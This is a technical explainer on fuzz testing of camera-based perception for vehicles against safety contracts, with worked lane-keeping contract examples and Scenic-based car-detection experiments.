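# Property-guided fuzz testing of camera-based perception against a safety contract

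## What it means to search for images that break a safety contract

In camera-based perception, software called a perception module, usually a neural network, turns camera images into estimates of the surrounding world, such as a car's distance from the centre of its lane or the distance to a pedestrian ahead. Cars, drones and aircraft steer by these estimates, and a bad one can cause a crash. A safety contract specifies which errors the module can make without making the vehicle unsafe. Property-guided fuzz testing searches for images that lead the module to make errors the contract doesn't allow. A program generates images of scenes, measures how close the module comes to breaking the contract on each, and uses those measurements to choose the next images.

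Unlike a search for contract violations, an ordinary test set measures the share of images a network gets right. A high share can hide particular conditions, such as low sun on a wet road, under which the network is wrong every time.

### From scene to motion

The chain begins with a scene: the actual positions of the vehicle, the road and everything on it, together with the light and the weather. The camera turns the scene into an image, the perception module turns the image into an estimate, and the controller turns the estimate into a command for the steering, throttle or brakes. Then the vehicle moves. That changes the scene, so the next image differs too, and engineers call the whole arrangement a closed loop. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write it in one line:

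xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e)))

Here xₜ is the vehicle's state at step t, e stands for conditions such as light, fog and rain, h is perception, g is the controller and f is the physics that determines the vehicle's next state. Their h covers the camera and the network together. For testing, it helps to separate them by writing h(camera(xₜ, e)), because the image is what a tester can change. Their example is a car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, using one network to detect vehicles and another to find the lane. Rain and fog can increase the perception errors, and in one of their simulated scenes the detector misses a vehicle.

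Engineers can write down f, because it is vehicle physics, and g, because it is a program they wrote, but they have no such description of the camera. The pixels it records for a pedestrian 20 m away vary with the color of the pedestrian's coat, the street lighting and the dirt on the lens. No formula lists all the images that correspond to "pedestrian at 20 m", and Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, regard a formal description of such a set as impossible. Without one, engineers cannot prove that the module never reports more than 22 m for that pedestrian, because the proof would have to cover every image in the set. Some researchers replace the camera with a simpler model. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) mentions plain error probabilities and noise parameters, and also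 detailed models of single systems such as aircraft landing cameras.

Astorga and colleagues take a different approach. Their perception contract is a condition on pairs of ground truth (the actual state of the scene) and estimate. Whenever a pair meets it, the controller's next action keeps the vehicle safe. Automated logic tools can then check whether the vehicle stays safe under the contract without considering images. To check whether the perception module meets the contract, which does depend on images, they fall back on extensive testing with images from the field and synthetic images of rare or borderline cases. Fuzzing is one way to produce the synthetic images.

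### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a fuzzer feeds a program many automatically altered inputs and records which ones make it fail. In *Coverage-Guided Fuzz Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), Sheikhi, Kim and colleagues credit fuzzing with finding bugs in compilers, image parsers and web browsers, and report that Microsoft and Google had run fuzzers continuously for over ten years.

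*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) describes the loop for image classifiers. It starts from seeds, images the network already labels correctly. The fuzzer picks a seed, alters it (by adding brightness, fog, rain or motion blur), runs the network on the result and computes a score. If the score shows a gain, the altered image joins the queue of seeds, where the fuzzer can alter it again later. Otherwise, the fuzzer discards it. An altered image that the network labels wrongly counts as a find and leaves the queue. The runs lasted up to 15,000 rounds.

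Keeping the promising images turns random alteration into a search. If light fog raises an image's score, the fuzzer may next add motion blur to that image, so it can reach a failure that needs both conditions in two small steps. But the rule for choosing seeds can also confine the search to descendants of a few seeds. Vekariya and colleagues found that 7% of the original seeds ever led to a failure under the selection rule of TensorFuzz, an early fuzzer for neural networks that favours recently altered images. A simple cap on how often the fuzzer may alter the descendants of any one seed raised that share to 78%.

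Each altered image also has to remain a fair test. In *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) fuzz systems that solve visual puzzles and discard every candidate whose correct answer has changed, because a system that changes its answer to match has not failed. For road scenes, the equivalent rules exclude images in which a pedestrian stands inside a parked lorry or fog hides the pedestrian completely. How much fog is too much is a matter of judgement, and the number of failures a tester reports depends on that choice.

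Falsification, a close relative of fuzzing used by control engineers, searches for an input that makes a simulated system violate a stated property. Sheikhi and colleagues see two differences between the methods. Falsification needs the property in a formal logic, while a fuzzer needs only some test for failure. Falsification also stops at one counterexample, while fuzzing aims for a varied collection of them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) adds a practical difference in running time. An ordinary program runs quickly, so a software fuzzer can waste runs, but simulating a vehicle takes much longer, so the search has to get more out of each run. Tests of camera perception use the fuzzer's loop and its goal of finding many different failures, and take the score from falsification.

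### What steers the search

A fuzzer can work without a score by drawing scenes at random or from a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that spreads evenly over the possibilities. No result then affects the next choice. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) call such samplers passive, and call those that use feedback from earlier simulations active. Their paper, *VERIFAI*, describes a toolkit of that name for testing AI-based systems in simulation. The advantage of random drawing is that the share of failures among the draws estimates the failure rate, provided the draws follow the frequencies of actual traffic. When failures are rare, though, nearly every draw fails to find one.

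Most fuzzers for neural networks score inputs by coverage, an idea from software testing, where a good input reaches lines of code that no earlier input has reached. A neural network runs the same code on every image, so testers measure its internal activity instead. Neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered once its activation passes a threshold. A finer version divides each neuron's range of activations during training into k sections and counts the sections that the test images reach. Surprise coverage measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images. In the experiments of Vekariya and colleagues, the k-section version took more than two days per run on average, while the fastest measure, which tracks distance from the centre of each class, took about two hours. The faster measures still reached similar coverage.

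Coverage is a weak guide to images that break a safety contract because nothing in it refers to pedestrians or lanes. The fuzzer will keep an image that triggers many unfamiliar activations even if the resulting estimate is perfect.

The search can instead take its score from the property itself. This score, called a margin, is a signed number that measures how far a test is from violating the property. It is positive while the property holds and negative once it fails. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The margin is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. With full throttle at the start and none later, the margin is +0.42, so the car passes, although it exceeds 120 shortly after the window closes. With full throttle throughout, the margin is −0.21, so the test is a counterexample. A pass/fail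 score would not distinguish the near miss from a test in which the car stayed far below the limit.

Signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, gives every statement such a margin, called its robustness. "Always" takes the lowest value over the period, "eventually" takes the highest, and "A and B" takes the lower of the values for A and B. Falsification then means minimising the robustness until it drops below zero. Because the minima and maxima give the function kinks and several local minima, the usual tools are optimisers that need only the function's values.

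A contract on single images needs no time at all. Suppose it lets the reported distance to a pedestrian exceed the true distance by at most 2 m, because a car that relies on too large a distance brakes too late. The margin is

m = 2 − (reported distance − true distance).

Take three invented images, each with a pedestrian 20 m ahead.

| Image | Reported distance | Overestimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
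| Noon | 20.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.5 |
| Dusk | 21.6 m | 1.6 m | 0.4 |
| Dusk with rain | 23 m | 3 m | −1 |

Before the fuzzer generates the rainy image, it has only the noon and dusk images, and both meet the contract. A fuzzer guided by the margin alters the dusk image next, because that image's margin of 0.4 is closer to zero than the noon image's 1.5. It might lower the sun, move the pedestrian, or add rain, which drops the margin to −1. An unguided fuzzer is as likely to alter the noon image, and so is a fuzzer guided by coverage if a bright shop window in that image activated neurons that no earlier image had activated.

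The margin is only a rough guide to where failures are. The network might fail on a pedestrian in a white coat in front of a white van at noon, even though an image that differs by one small change has a comfortable margin of 1.5. A search that always favours the smallest margin would find that failure late or never. If the network misses the pedestrian entirely, it reports no distance, and the tester has to decide what number to enter. The toy contract is also one-sided. A report of 12 m gets a margin of 10, the best score so far, although the car would brake hard for no reason. If a contract limits both a distance in metres and a heading in degrees, the margin depends on how the tester scales one against the other. Wen and colleagues combine five scores in different units and avoid this problem by using only each candidate's rank among the others.

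They also ran a comparison relevant to the choice of score, though only on handwritten sums, Sudoku grids and similar puzzles. One of their five scores is the network's rating of the highest-rated wrong answer minus its rating of the right one, which is a margin with the sign reversed. Used alone, this score found more failures than random choice or any of five rules based on the network's internal activity, in all nine pairings of task and model.

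Measuring neuron coverage requires access to the inside of the network, but a tester can compute the margin from only the estimate and the ground truth. The tester can therefore use the margin on a module that a supplier delivers as a sealed product.

### The search problem

With the margin in hand, the problem takes a compact form. Let s be the scene parameters, the adjustable quantities that define a scene, such as the pedestrian's position, the coat, the hour and the rain. Let render(s) be the image that a graphics program draws from them, gt(s) the ground truth, h the perception module and m the margin of the contract. The task is to find a valid s for which

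m(gt(s), h(render(s))) < 0.

In the toy example, gt(s) is the pedestrian's true distance, which is one of the numbers in s. Starting from a description of the scene is convenient because the description already contains the ground truth, which someone would have to measure if we started from a photograph.

Researchers in this area often use Scenic and AirSim. Scenic is a language for describing scenes and how they vary randomly, and it needs a separate renderer or simulator to turn a description into an image, as Dreossi and colleagues explain in the *VERIFAI* paper. AirSim is a simulator that renders such scenes as camera images for drones and cars.

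The formula uses render in place of the real camera. A violating image therefore shows how the module responds to a rendered image, and it is evidence about the road only to the extent that the rendering resembles what the camera would have recorded. The formula also requires only a single s. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes finding any failure from two harder goals, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. The number of violating images a fuzzer finds does not measure how often a driver would encounter them.

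### Changing the scene or changing the pixels

Much of the earlier work on fooling neural networks changed an image's pixels rather than the scene it showed. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) describes the standard version, which takes an image x and a classifier F and looks for the smallest change δ that makes F(x + δ) a wrong label. One well-known method computes how the network's error responds to each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the error. The picture looks the same to a person, so the correct label is unchanged and the test is fair in that sense. But weather and traffic are unlikely to produce exactly that pattern, and even a 640 by 480 colour image has 921,600 numbers to adjust.

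Changing the scene means adjusting a few meaningful quantities. *SADA* (2018) gives a shift in the camera's viewpoint and a change in the weather as examples, and focuses more on which ranges of such quantities fool a system than on individual images that do. A scene change can alter almost every pixel at once. It can also alter the ground truth, which is harmless as long as the scene description supplies the new value.

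In one *VERIFAI* experiment, a broken-down car and some traffic cones block the road, and a network estimates the distance to the cones so that an approaching car can change lanes once they are less than 15 m away. Dreossi and colleagues let the search vary the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the approaching one. The search found a scene in which the network fails to detect the orange cones because the car behind them is also orange, so the lane change starts too late and the cars collide. An engineer can act on this finding much more easily than on a list of 921,600 pixel shifts.

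The fog and blur filters in *FuzzInsight* fall in between. They imitate weather and camera faults and change the whole picture, but they have no underlying scene to adjust.

### When the module fails and the vehicle does not

The orange-car scene involved both a component violation and a system violation. A component violation occurs when the perception module breaks its contract. A system violation occurs when the vehicle breaks its own safety property, by hitting something or leaving its lane. Dreossi and colleagues argued in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* that researchers had focused too much on the network alone, since many of the inputs that fool it may not harm the vehicle.

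Astorga and colleagues give an example from lane keeping. A car drives in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, close to the middle lane and pointing towards it. The network detects only two lanes, so the controller treats the car as being in the left one and holds its heading when it should steer right. At low speed the car still satisfies the invariant, the condition that the safety proof requires at every step, but at higher speed it does not. Someone who monitored only the slow car would have passed the estimate as safe. The estimate violates the contract whatever the car's speed, because the contract has to hold for all speeds.

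An image that violates the contract removes the guarantee of safety, but it does not necessarily cause a crash. How far the two differ depends on the contract, since one in a simple logical form may exclude some estimates that the controller could have tolerated. Finding out what an error does to the vehicle requires running the control loop. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did so without images, by inserting errors directly into what the controller receives. They simulated 18,356 crossings of a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with an inserted error. Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and drifting angles all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift did not, but it brought the car significantly closer to the nearest vehicle. That error therefore reduced the system's margin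 but left it above zero, at least at that junction.

A vehicle can also leave its lane when its perception module meets the contract. Astorga and colleagues prove that a vehicle whose module always meets the contract stays safe, but the proof assumes that their model allows for everything the real car and road can do. If the road is more slippery than the model permits, the car can slide out of its lane even though every estimate is correct. No search over images will find that failure. A search over whole simulated drives can find it if the simulator includes such roads, but each test requires a full run, while a contract test requires one image.

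## Lane keeping: deriving a contract for the camera from the controller

The 2 m limit in the pedestrian example was invented. Astorga and colleagues calculate such limits from the controller by finding which wrong estimates it can act on without endangering the car. Their main test case is a small electric vehicle in the Gazebo robot simulator. A network called LaneNet finds the lane lines in each camera image, and the perception module uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of its lane and how far its heading deviates from the road's direction.

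### The invariant

Let y be the car's actual distance to the left of the centre line, in metres, and θ its actual heading in radians, where zero means straight along the road and negative values point to the right. The module reports two numbers, d and ψ, which equal −y and −θ when perception is perfect. From these the controller, a well-known design called the Stanley controller, computes a steering angle

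δ = ψ + arctan(0.45 d / v),

where v is the speed. It never steers more than 0.61 rad (about 35 degrees) either way. A textbook model of the car then gives the position and heading one twentieth of a second later:

y′ = y + 0.05 v sin(θ + δ)

θ′ = θ + 0.05 v sin(δ) / 1.75

The 1.75 is the distance between the axles in metres.

The safety property requires the car to stay within 2 m of the centre line, half the width of the lane. The proof needs a stronger condition, because a car 1.99 m from the line and pointing outwards satisfies the property now but breaks it a moment later. The stronger condition combines the car's distance from the centre line, y, and its heading relative to the road, θ, into one number, V = √(y² + θ²), and requires that V never grows from one step to the next. The car starts within 1.2 m of the line and within 15 degrees of the road's direction, so V starts at 1.23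 or less. If V never grows, the car stays within 1.23 m of the line, which satisfies the safety property.

The controller can maintain this invariant when perception is perfect. A wrong estimate changes the steering angle, but the error is tolerable if V still does not increase, because the invariant is then preserved. The perception contract is a formula that holds for a pair of ground truth and estimate only if the error is tolerable in every state consistent with that ground truth. Astorga and colleagues expect larger errors to be tolerable when the car is in the middle of the lane and well aligned than when it is at the edge and pointing outwards.

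The strict version of the invariant turned out to be a nuisance near the centre. Suppose the car is 2 cm to the right of the line and the module places it 1 cm to the left. The controller steers gently right, V grows, and the invariant fails, although nothing dangerous has happened. The relaxed version therefore lets V grow as long as it stays below a threshold ρ, which the experiments set to 1:

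V′ ≤ max(V, ρ)

The car still can't leave the lane, because V stays at or below 1.23 either way.

### What the theorem needs

The contract guarantees that the car stays safe if three conditions hold. The model of the car must allow every move that the real car can make. The invariant must hold for the controller and the model under perfect perception, and it must exclude all unsafe states. Every estimate the perception module produces in operation must meet the contract. The proof is by induction: the car starts inside the invariant, and at each step the contract ensures that the next steering command keeps the model inside it. The real car also stays inside, because the model covers everything the real car can do.

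Miao and colleagues later named the two halves of the definition correctness and conformance. A contract is correct if everything it accepts preserves the invariant, and the module conforms if the contract accepts all its estimates. A solver can decide correctness from the equations above, while fuzzing tests conformance.

The definition also covers only modules that estimate the state from a single image. Many real modules combine a sequence of frames, and Astorga and colleagues leave that case to later work.

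### Learning the formula

To build contracts, the group rendered 24,144 images of roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn, with the car's position and heading drawn uniformly from the starting range. LaneNet processed each image. The constraint solver Gurobi then checked whether the resulting estimate preserved the invariant, and labelled the pair of true state and estimate positive or negative. The group divided the range of positions and headings into 40 regions, with roughly 600 images in each, and learned a separate contract for every region.

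Learning alternates between two programs. The first, the learner, fits a decision tree that separates the positive pairs from the negative ones without error. Each test in the tree compares a sum or difference of the quantities with a constant. The second program, again Gurobi, searches for any pair of numbers that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant, including pairs LaneNet has never produced. If it finds one, the learner adds it to the data as a negative example and fits a new tree. If it finds none, the tree is the contract.

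In a region where every image gave a tolerable estimate, the data contain no negative examples at first, so a tree that accepts everything fits them perfectly. Gurobi then supplies a negative example, such as an estimate that puts the car far on the wrong side of the line, and the next tree must include a test that excludes it. When the speed could vary between 2.5 and 3 m/s, the safe regions took about 15 such rounds on average with a tree that could use all four quantities, and one region took 141.

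Gurobi approximates the trigonometric functions, so it sometimes returned spurious counterexamples that the tree already excluded. When it returned only spurious ones, the group accepted the contract, though they concede that such a contract isn't strictly proven.

### How well it worked

The second test case was a small farm robot that drives at 0.2 m/s between rows of corn 0.76 m apart. It has a different network (ResNet-18) and different steering. Its safety property also limits the heading to 30 degrees, because beyond that angle the camera faces the crops and perception fails. The group collected 7,733 pairs for this robot from five simulated fields.

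The table shows how many regions the loop found a contract for. A region counts as safe if every training image in it led to a tolerable estimate, and as unsafe otherwise. "Errors only" means the tree could use only the differences between ground truth and estimate, while "all four" means it could use y, θ, d and ψ separately.

| System and invariant | Tree uses | Safe regions solved | Unsafe regions solved |
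|---|---|---|---|
| Lane, strict, 2.8 m/s | errors only | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| Lane, strict, 2.8 m/s | all four | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| Lane, relaxed, 2.8 m/s | errors only | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Lane, relaxed, 2.8 m/s | all four | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Lane, relaxed, 2.5–3 m/s | errors only | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Lane, relaxed, 2.5–3 m/s | all four | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| Crop rows, relaxed | errors only | 14 of 14 | 4 of 11 |
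| Crop rows, relaxed | all four | 14 of 14 | 11 of 11 |

(The paper's prose claims all 30 safe regions for the relaxed invariant at 2.8 m/s with all four quantities, but its own tables point to 26.)

Random sampling had already found failures in the unsafe regions. When the car is at the edge of the road and faces away from the centre, LaneNet often fails and the controller drives off the road. A guided search is more useful in the safe regions, where random sampling found no failures in around 600 images per region. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 200.

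The group then tested the contracts on new images from 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds, each with at least 400 images. They measured how often the contract's verdict agreed with a direct check of the invariant, which they call precision but is more usually called accuracy. With the relaxed invariant, it was about 99.9% in safe regions and 79.59% or 88.57% in unsafe ones, depending on which quantities the tree used. With the strict invariant, it was 53.58% in unsafe regions with all four quantities and just over 90% in the other three settings. The crop-row contracts scored 100% in safe regions. In unsafe ones, they scored 83.33% with errors only and 99.49% with all four quantities.

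For a fuzzer, the direction of the contract's mistakes matters more than their number. A correct contract never accepts an estimate that breaks the invariant, so apart from numerical errors, every disagreement must be an estimate that the contract rejected but the controller could have tolerated. In the 53.58% setting, about 46% of all test images are therefore false alarms. In the safe regions with the relaxed invariant, only about one in a thousand is, but real violations there may be even rarer, in which case most of the violations a fuzzer reports would be false alarms.

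Simpler contracts do worse on this count. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) had already proposed replacing perception with a set of possible outputs that preserves the invariant. Astorga and colleagues compared their trees with such abstractions, built from simple shapes such as spheres. The shapes took about 5 seconds per region to compute, compared with more than 90 for the trees. But in unsafe regions they covered an average of 51% of the tolerable training pairs, and none in the worst region.

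### A contract worked through

One published contract applies when the car is between 0.6 and 1.2 m to the left of the centre line and its heading is between −0.16 and −0.10 rad, so it is already pointing back towards the line:

- If y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, the estimate passes when y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415.
- Otherwise, it passes when θ + ψ < 0.132.

With perfect perception, y + θ + d + ψ is zero, because d cancels y and ψ cancels θ. The sum is a kind of total error, although it adds metres to radians.

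Suppose the car is at y = 0.9 with θ = −0.13, and the module estimates the heading correctly, so ψ = 0.13. The total error is then 0.9 + d, the amount by which the module places the car too close to the line. If d = −0.75, the error is 0.15 m. This is below 0.163, so only the condition on θ + ψ applies, and the estimate passes because θ + ψ is zero. If d = −0.70, the error is 0.20 m, and the stricter pair of conditions applies. The estimate fails because y + θ − ψ is 0.64 and must be at least 0.859.

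The contract sets no such limit on errors in the other direction. A reported value of d = −1.5 satisfies it, and the car only turns back towards the line more sharply.

To guide a search, this verdict has to become a margin. Each comparison turns into a difference, "and" becomes the minimum as in signal temporal logic, and "or" becomes the maximum. Writing s for the total error, the margin is

m = max( min(s − 0.163, y + θ − ψ − 0.859, 0.415 − s), min(0.163 − s, 0.132 − θ − ψ) ).

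| Reported d | s | First minimum | Second minimum | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0.15 | −0.219 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| −0.70 | 0.20 | −0.219 | −0.037 | −0.037 |

Suppose a fuzzer has rendered this scene twice, and LaneNet reports d = −0.86 by day and −0.75 at dawn (both numbers are invented). The margins are 0.123 and 0.013, so the fuzzer works on the dawn scene, perhaps adding lanes or shifting the car by a few centimetres. If LaneNet reports −0.70 for one variant with the car still at 0.9 m, the margin is −0.037 and the fuzzer has found an image that violates the contract. Evaluating a contract takes about 0.003 seconds, so nearly all the time goes to rendering the image and running the network.

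The formula can give a margin of zero even when no violation is nearby. With the car at y = 1.15 and the same heading, y + θ − ψ is 0.89, which satisfies the 0.859 condition, so every total error below 0.415 passes. Yet the margin drops to zero at an error of exactly 0.163, because the tree switches branches there. A fuzzer would converge on that point and find no violation. A tester could avoid this by measuring the distance to the nearest estimate that the contract rejects. The 40 contracts also have no common scale, so a margin of 0.01 in one region may mean something quite different from 0.01 in the next. The simplest solution is to run a separate search in each region.

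### Violating images that do no harm

For the car at y = 1.15, the contract tolerates a distance error of up to 0.415 m, but at y = 0.9 it tolerates only 0.163 m, even though a larger tolerance would be expected on physical grounds closer to the centre. The learner placed the thresholds to separate positive from negative examples, and the resulting tree does not necessarily accept every tolerable estimate.

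The failing estimate of −0.70 shows how large the gap can be. V is 0.909 before the step. At 2.8 m/s, a perfect estimate lowers it to 0.890 in one step, and the estimate of −0.70 lowers it to 0.894. Even the strict invariant therefore holds, and the car returns towards the line slightly more slowly than it should. If the heading estimate is correct, V grows only when the module places the car more than about 7 cm on the wrong side of the line, an error of almost a metre. No estimate could break the relaxed invariant with ρ = 1 in one step from this state, because even full left lock raises V only to 0.968.

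So the contract is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A tester who finds a violating image can rule out many false alarms with little computation by putting the estimate through the controller and car equations, which is how the group labelled its training data. If the estimate breaks the invariant in that single step, a closed-loop run is worth doing.

### The comparison nobody seems to have run

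Astorga and colleagues suggested using their contracts to guide falsification and comparing the result with ordinary falsification, which searches over whole simulated drives. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done so.

Later work has put contracts to other uses. Miao and colleagues use them in reverse while the car is driving. They infer the set of states that could have produced an estimate, and let the controller act on the riskiest one. This kept the car safe in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, and it lengthened the corrected drives by 2.8% on average. The other 12 failed because the inferred sets, which the group learned from data, didn't always contain the true state. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) and *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended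 contracts to landing aircraft. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023), which takes the ordinary falsification approach, proposes comparing the estimated position with the simulator's true one, but only to diagnose failures after the search has found them.

The nearest precedent for the proposal is Yang and Ozay (2021), *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, which also uses a known model of the vehicle to find dangerous sensing errors. The method works backwards from the unsafe states, looking at each step for a sensor reading that would make the controller choose a command leading there. The controller can be a black box. In one example, a vehicle has to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. False readings near the dividing line report the vehicle on the wrong side, so the controller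 switches back and forth until it is too late to avoid the obstacle. Random simulation has trouble finding such cases.

For cameras, Yang and Ozay replace the true image with one taken from a slightly different position, so the search varies a position instead of pixels. Their justification assumes that a small movement changes the image at most proportionally, which they admit is rarely true of real cameras. Their method therefore finds errors that would be dangerous but does not show whether fog or low sun would cause them, whereas a contract-guided fuzzer would start from those conditions.

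Such a fuzzer could examine 400 unrelated scenes with the same amount of rendering as one 20-second drive, in which consecutive images look much alike. But with a contract as unreliable as the strict, four-quantity one, it could use most of its budget on harmless images.

### Contracts written by hand

Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write contracts like theirs. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta wrote much coarser ones by hand and then tuned them. They tested a driving agent called InterFuser in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a three-lane highway with two other cars. Their *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* lists InterFuser's sensors as three colour cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so the agent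 doesn't rely on cameras alone.

The perception contract limits the error in another car's position along the road to 2 m. It also requires the module to assign that car to the correct lane and to recognise when it is ahead. The control contract requires braking whenever the estimates place the nearest car ahead within the braking distance plus 1 m. At InterFuser's top speed of 5 m/s, the assumed braking distance is 2.7 m.

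A contract of this kind can be too weak or too strong, and the group checked for each problem differently. If it is too weak, the component contracts together don't rule out a crash, and a model checker (a program that explores the possible behaviours of a simplified model) finds a counterexample. In one, the car went from no danger to being unable to stop in time within a single one-second step, so the group added an assumption about the surrounding traffic to exclude such jumps. If a contract is too strong, acceptable behaviour in CARLA violates it, and the group has to loosen it. Simulation also showed that some definitions were too crude. The model treated cars as points, but a car whose centre is in the next lane can still have a corner in yours, so the group redefined distances in terms of the corners. And since InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 m, the group stopped counting cars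 farther away as "ahead".

The group used the contracts to evaluate the simulation runs, but not to choose them. The model checker generated 144 scenarios to cover combinations of the other cars' positions, and the group ran each in two kinds of weather, at about 4.5 minutes per run. Of the 288 runs, 62 ended in a crash, and in 58 of those the perception module violated its contract during the dangerous moments just before impact. But it violated the contract at some point in 169 runs, so at least 107 runs had a violation and no crash.

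## Car detection: describing road scenes in Scenic

The lane-keeping scenes varied in only a few ways. When a scene includes other cars, a tester has to place each one, and most random placements are useless. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scenic* that if a program places 12 cars uniformly at random, some face sideways and others overlap. Their language, Scenic, lets a tester rule out such scenes. Each Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run draws one scene from it.

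### A short program

This program for the driving simulator CARLA describes a road with one car ahead and another badly parked at the kerb.

```
param map = localPath('Town01.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town01'
model scenic.simulators.carla.model
param weather = Uniform('ClearNoon', 'HardRainSunset')

ego = new Car
lead = new Car ahead of ego by Range(5, 30)
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
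parked = new Car left of spot by 0.3,
    facing Range(-15, 15) deg relative to roadDirection

require ego can see parked
require[0.7] (distance from ego to parked) < 20
```

The first two lines name the map. The third loads a library that defines what a car is and where the map has roads and kerbs. The fourth picks one of two kinds of weather with equal probability.

The `ego` object is the car with the camera. The program doesn't specify its position, so Scenic uses the library's default, which is a random point on the road, facing in the direction of traffic. Scenic places the `lead` car 5 to 30 m ahead of `ego`, choosing the distance uniformly at random. It then picks a random point on the stretch of kerb visible from `ego` and places `parked` 30 cm to the left of that point, turned by up to 15 degrees from the road's direction. The 30 cm gap is between the kerb and the car's side, so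 the position of the car's centre depends on its width, which depends on the randomly chosen model, and Scenic handles such dependencies automatically.

The first `require` line is a hard constraint, so Scenic rejects any scene in which `lead` completely hides the parked car. The second is a soft constraint, which Scenic enforces with probability 0.7 and otherwise ignores. If 40% of scenes would have the parked car within 20 m without this constraint, the share rises to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 82% with it. The tester gets many close cars and still some distant ones. Scenic also applies some constraints that aren't written in the program, such as the rule that objects can't overlap.

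The line `mutate parked` would add random noise to the car's position and heading, with default standard deviations of 1 m and 5 degrees. This works like a fuzzer's mutation step, but it changes the scene instead of the pixels.

### From program to image

Suppose Scenic puts `ego` 10 m before a sharp bend and draws a gap of 25 m. The other car then lands on the pavement, so Scenic discards the whole scene and starts again. This method, rejection sampling, preserves the distribution the tester asked for. For example, if a program draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and requires it to exceed 0.5, the accepted numbers are uniform between 0.5 and 1. Rejected scenes waste work and hinder a guided search. If the constraints contradict each other, the sampler never finishes. Fremont and colleagues found that every reasonable program they tried needed at most a few hundred attempts, which took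 a few seconds.

Scenic reduces the waste by pruning, which means removing impossible positions before it starts sampling. The centre of a car 1.8 m wide can't lie within 0.9 m of the road's edge, so Scenic excludes that margin. If two cars must face opposite ways within 30 m of each other, Scenic keeps only stretches of road with opposing traffic within 30 m. A similar rule removes roads too narrow for a group of cars, unless another road is close enough to hold the rest of the group. A 2022 paper by Fremont, Kim and colleagues, also called *Scenic*, added a rule for moving objects. Under this rule, a car that has to reach a junction within 10 seconds at no more than 15 m/s must start within 150 m of it. Pruning could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more. To allow this analysis, the language forbids `if` statements that depend on random values, except where a program describes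 how an object behaves over time.

*Scenic*, a 2025 project page from UC Santa Cruz's Open Source Program Office (OSPO), reports that in some large test campaigns Scenic spends substantial time sampling to find scenes that meet all the constraints.

An accepted scene is a list of objects with their properties. Scenic's *Interfacing to New Simulators* describes how a short program reads this list through Scenic's Python interface and recreates the scene in a simulator, which renders the image. In the notation of the search problem, Scenic samples s and the simulator is render. The tester can compute the true distance to the parked car from two positions in the list, but a car detector outputs boxes in the image, so the tester also needs the true boxes, which the simulator can supply.

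### The 2019 study in Grand Theft Auto V

Fremont and colleagues tried Scenic on squeezeDet, a neural network that draws a box around each car it finds, using images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both are now old, so the results demonstrate the method but are weak evidence about the detectors in today's cars. The game has no language for describing scenes, so the group wrote a plug-in that calls its internal functions to create cars, place the camera and set the time and weather.

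The group measured precision, the share of the detector's boxes that match a real car, and recall, the share of real cars that it finds. They trained the network on 4,000 images of one to four cars facing within 10 degrees of the road's direction. On 200 new images from the same programs, precision was 83.1% and recall 92.6%. When they fixed the time and weather, precision was 85.7% and recall 94.3% at noon in sunshine, compared with 72.8% and 92.8% at midnight in rain. On rainy nights, the detector found about as many cars as usual but drew more boxes where there was no car, or more than one box around the same car. The group suspected that the training set contained too few rainy nights.

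In a second experiment, the group took 5,000 images from *Driving in the Matrix*, a dataset of screenshots from random drives in the game, and replaced 250 of them with Scenic images in which one car partly hides another. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on such overlapping cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9% and recall from 65.7% to 67.3%. Results on the original kind of image stayed within 0.2 points. The paper calls the improvement significant, but the gain in precision is no larger than the 6.1-point spread it reports for the baseline runs, so a developer who retrained only once might not have noticed it.

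The third experiment is the closest to fuzzing. The group started from one failure, where the network had reported three cars in an image of a single car seen from behind at a slight angle. They wrote variations of the scene, generated 150 images from each and measured the network's precision on them. If precision rises when a feature varies, the failure probably depended on that feature.

| What varied | Precision |
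|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Position, heading and colour, all slightly | 62.8% |
| Position, but close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, with the same viewing angle | 58.9% |
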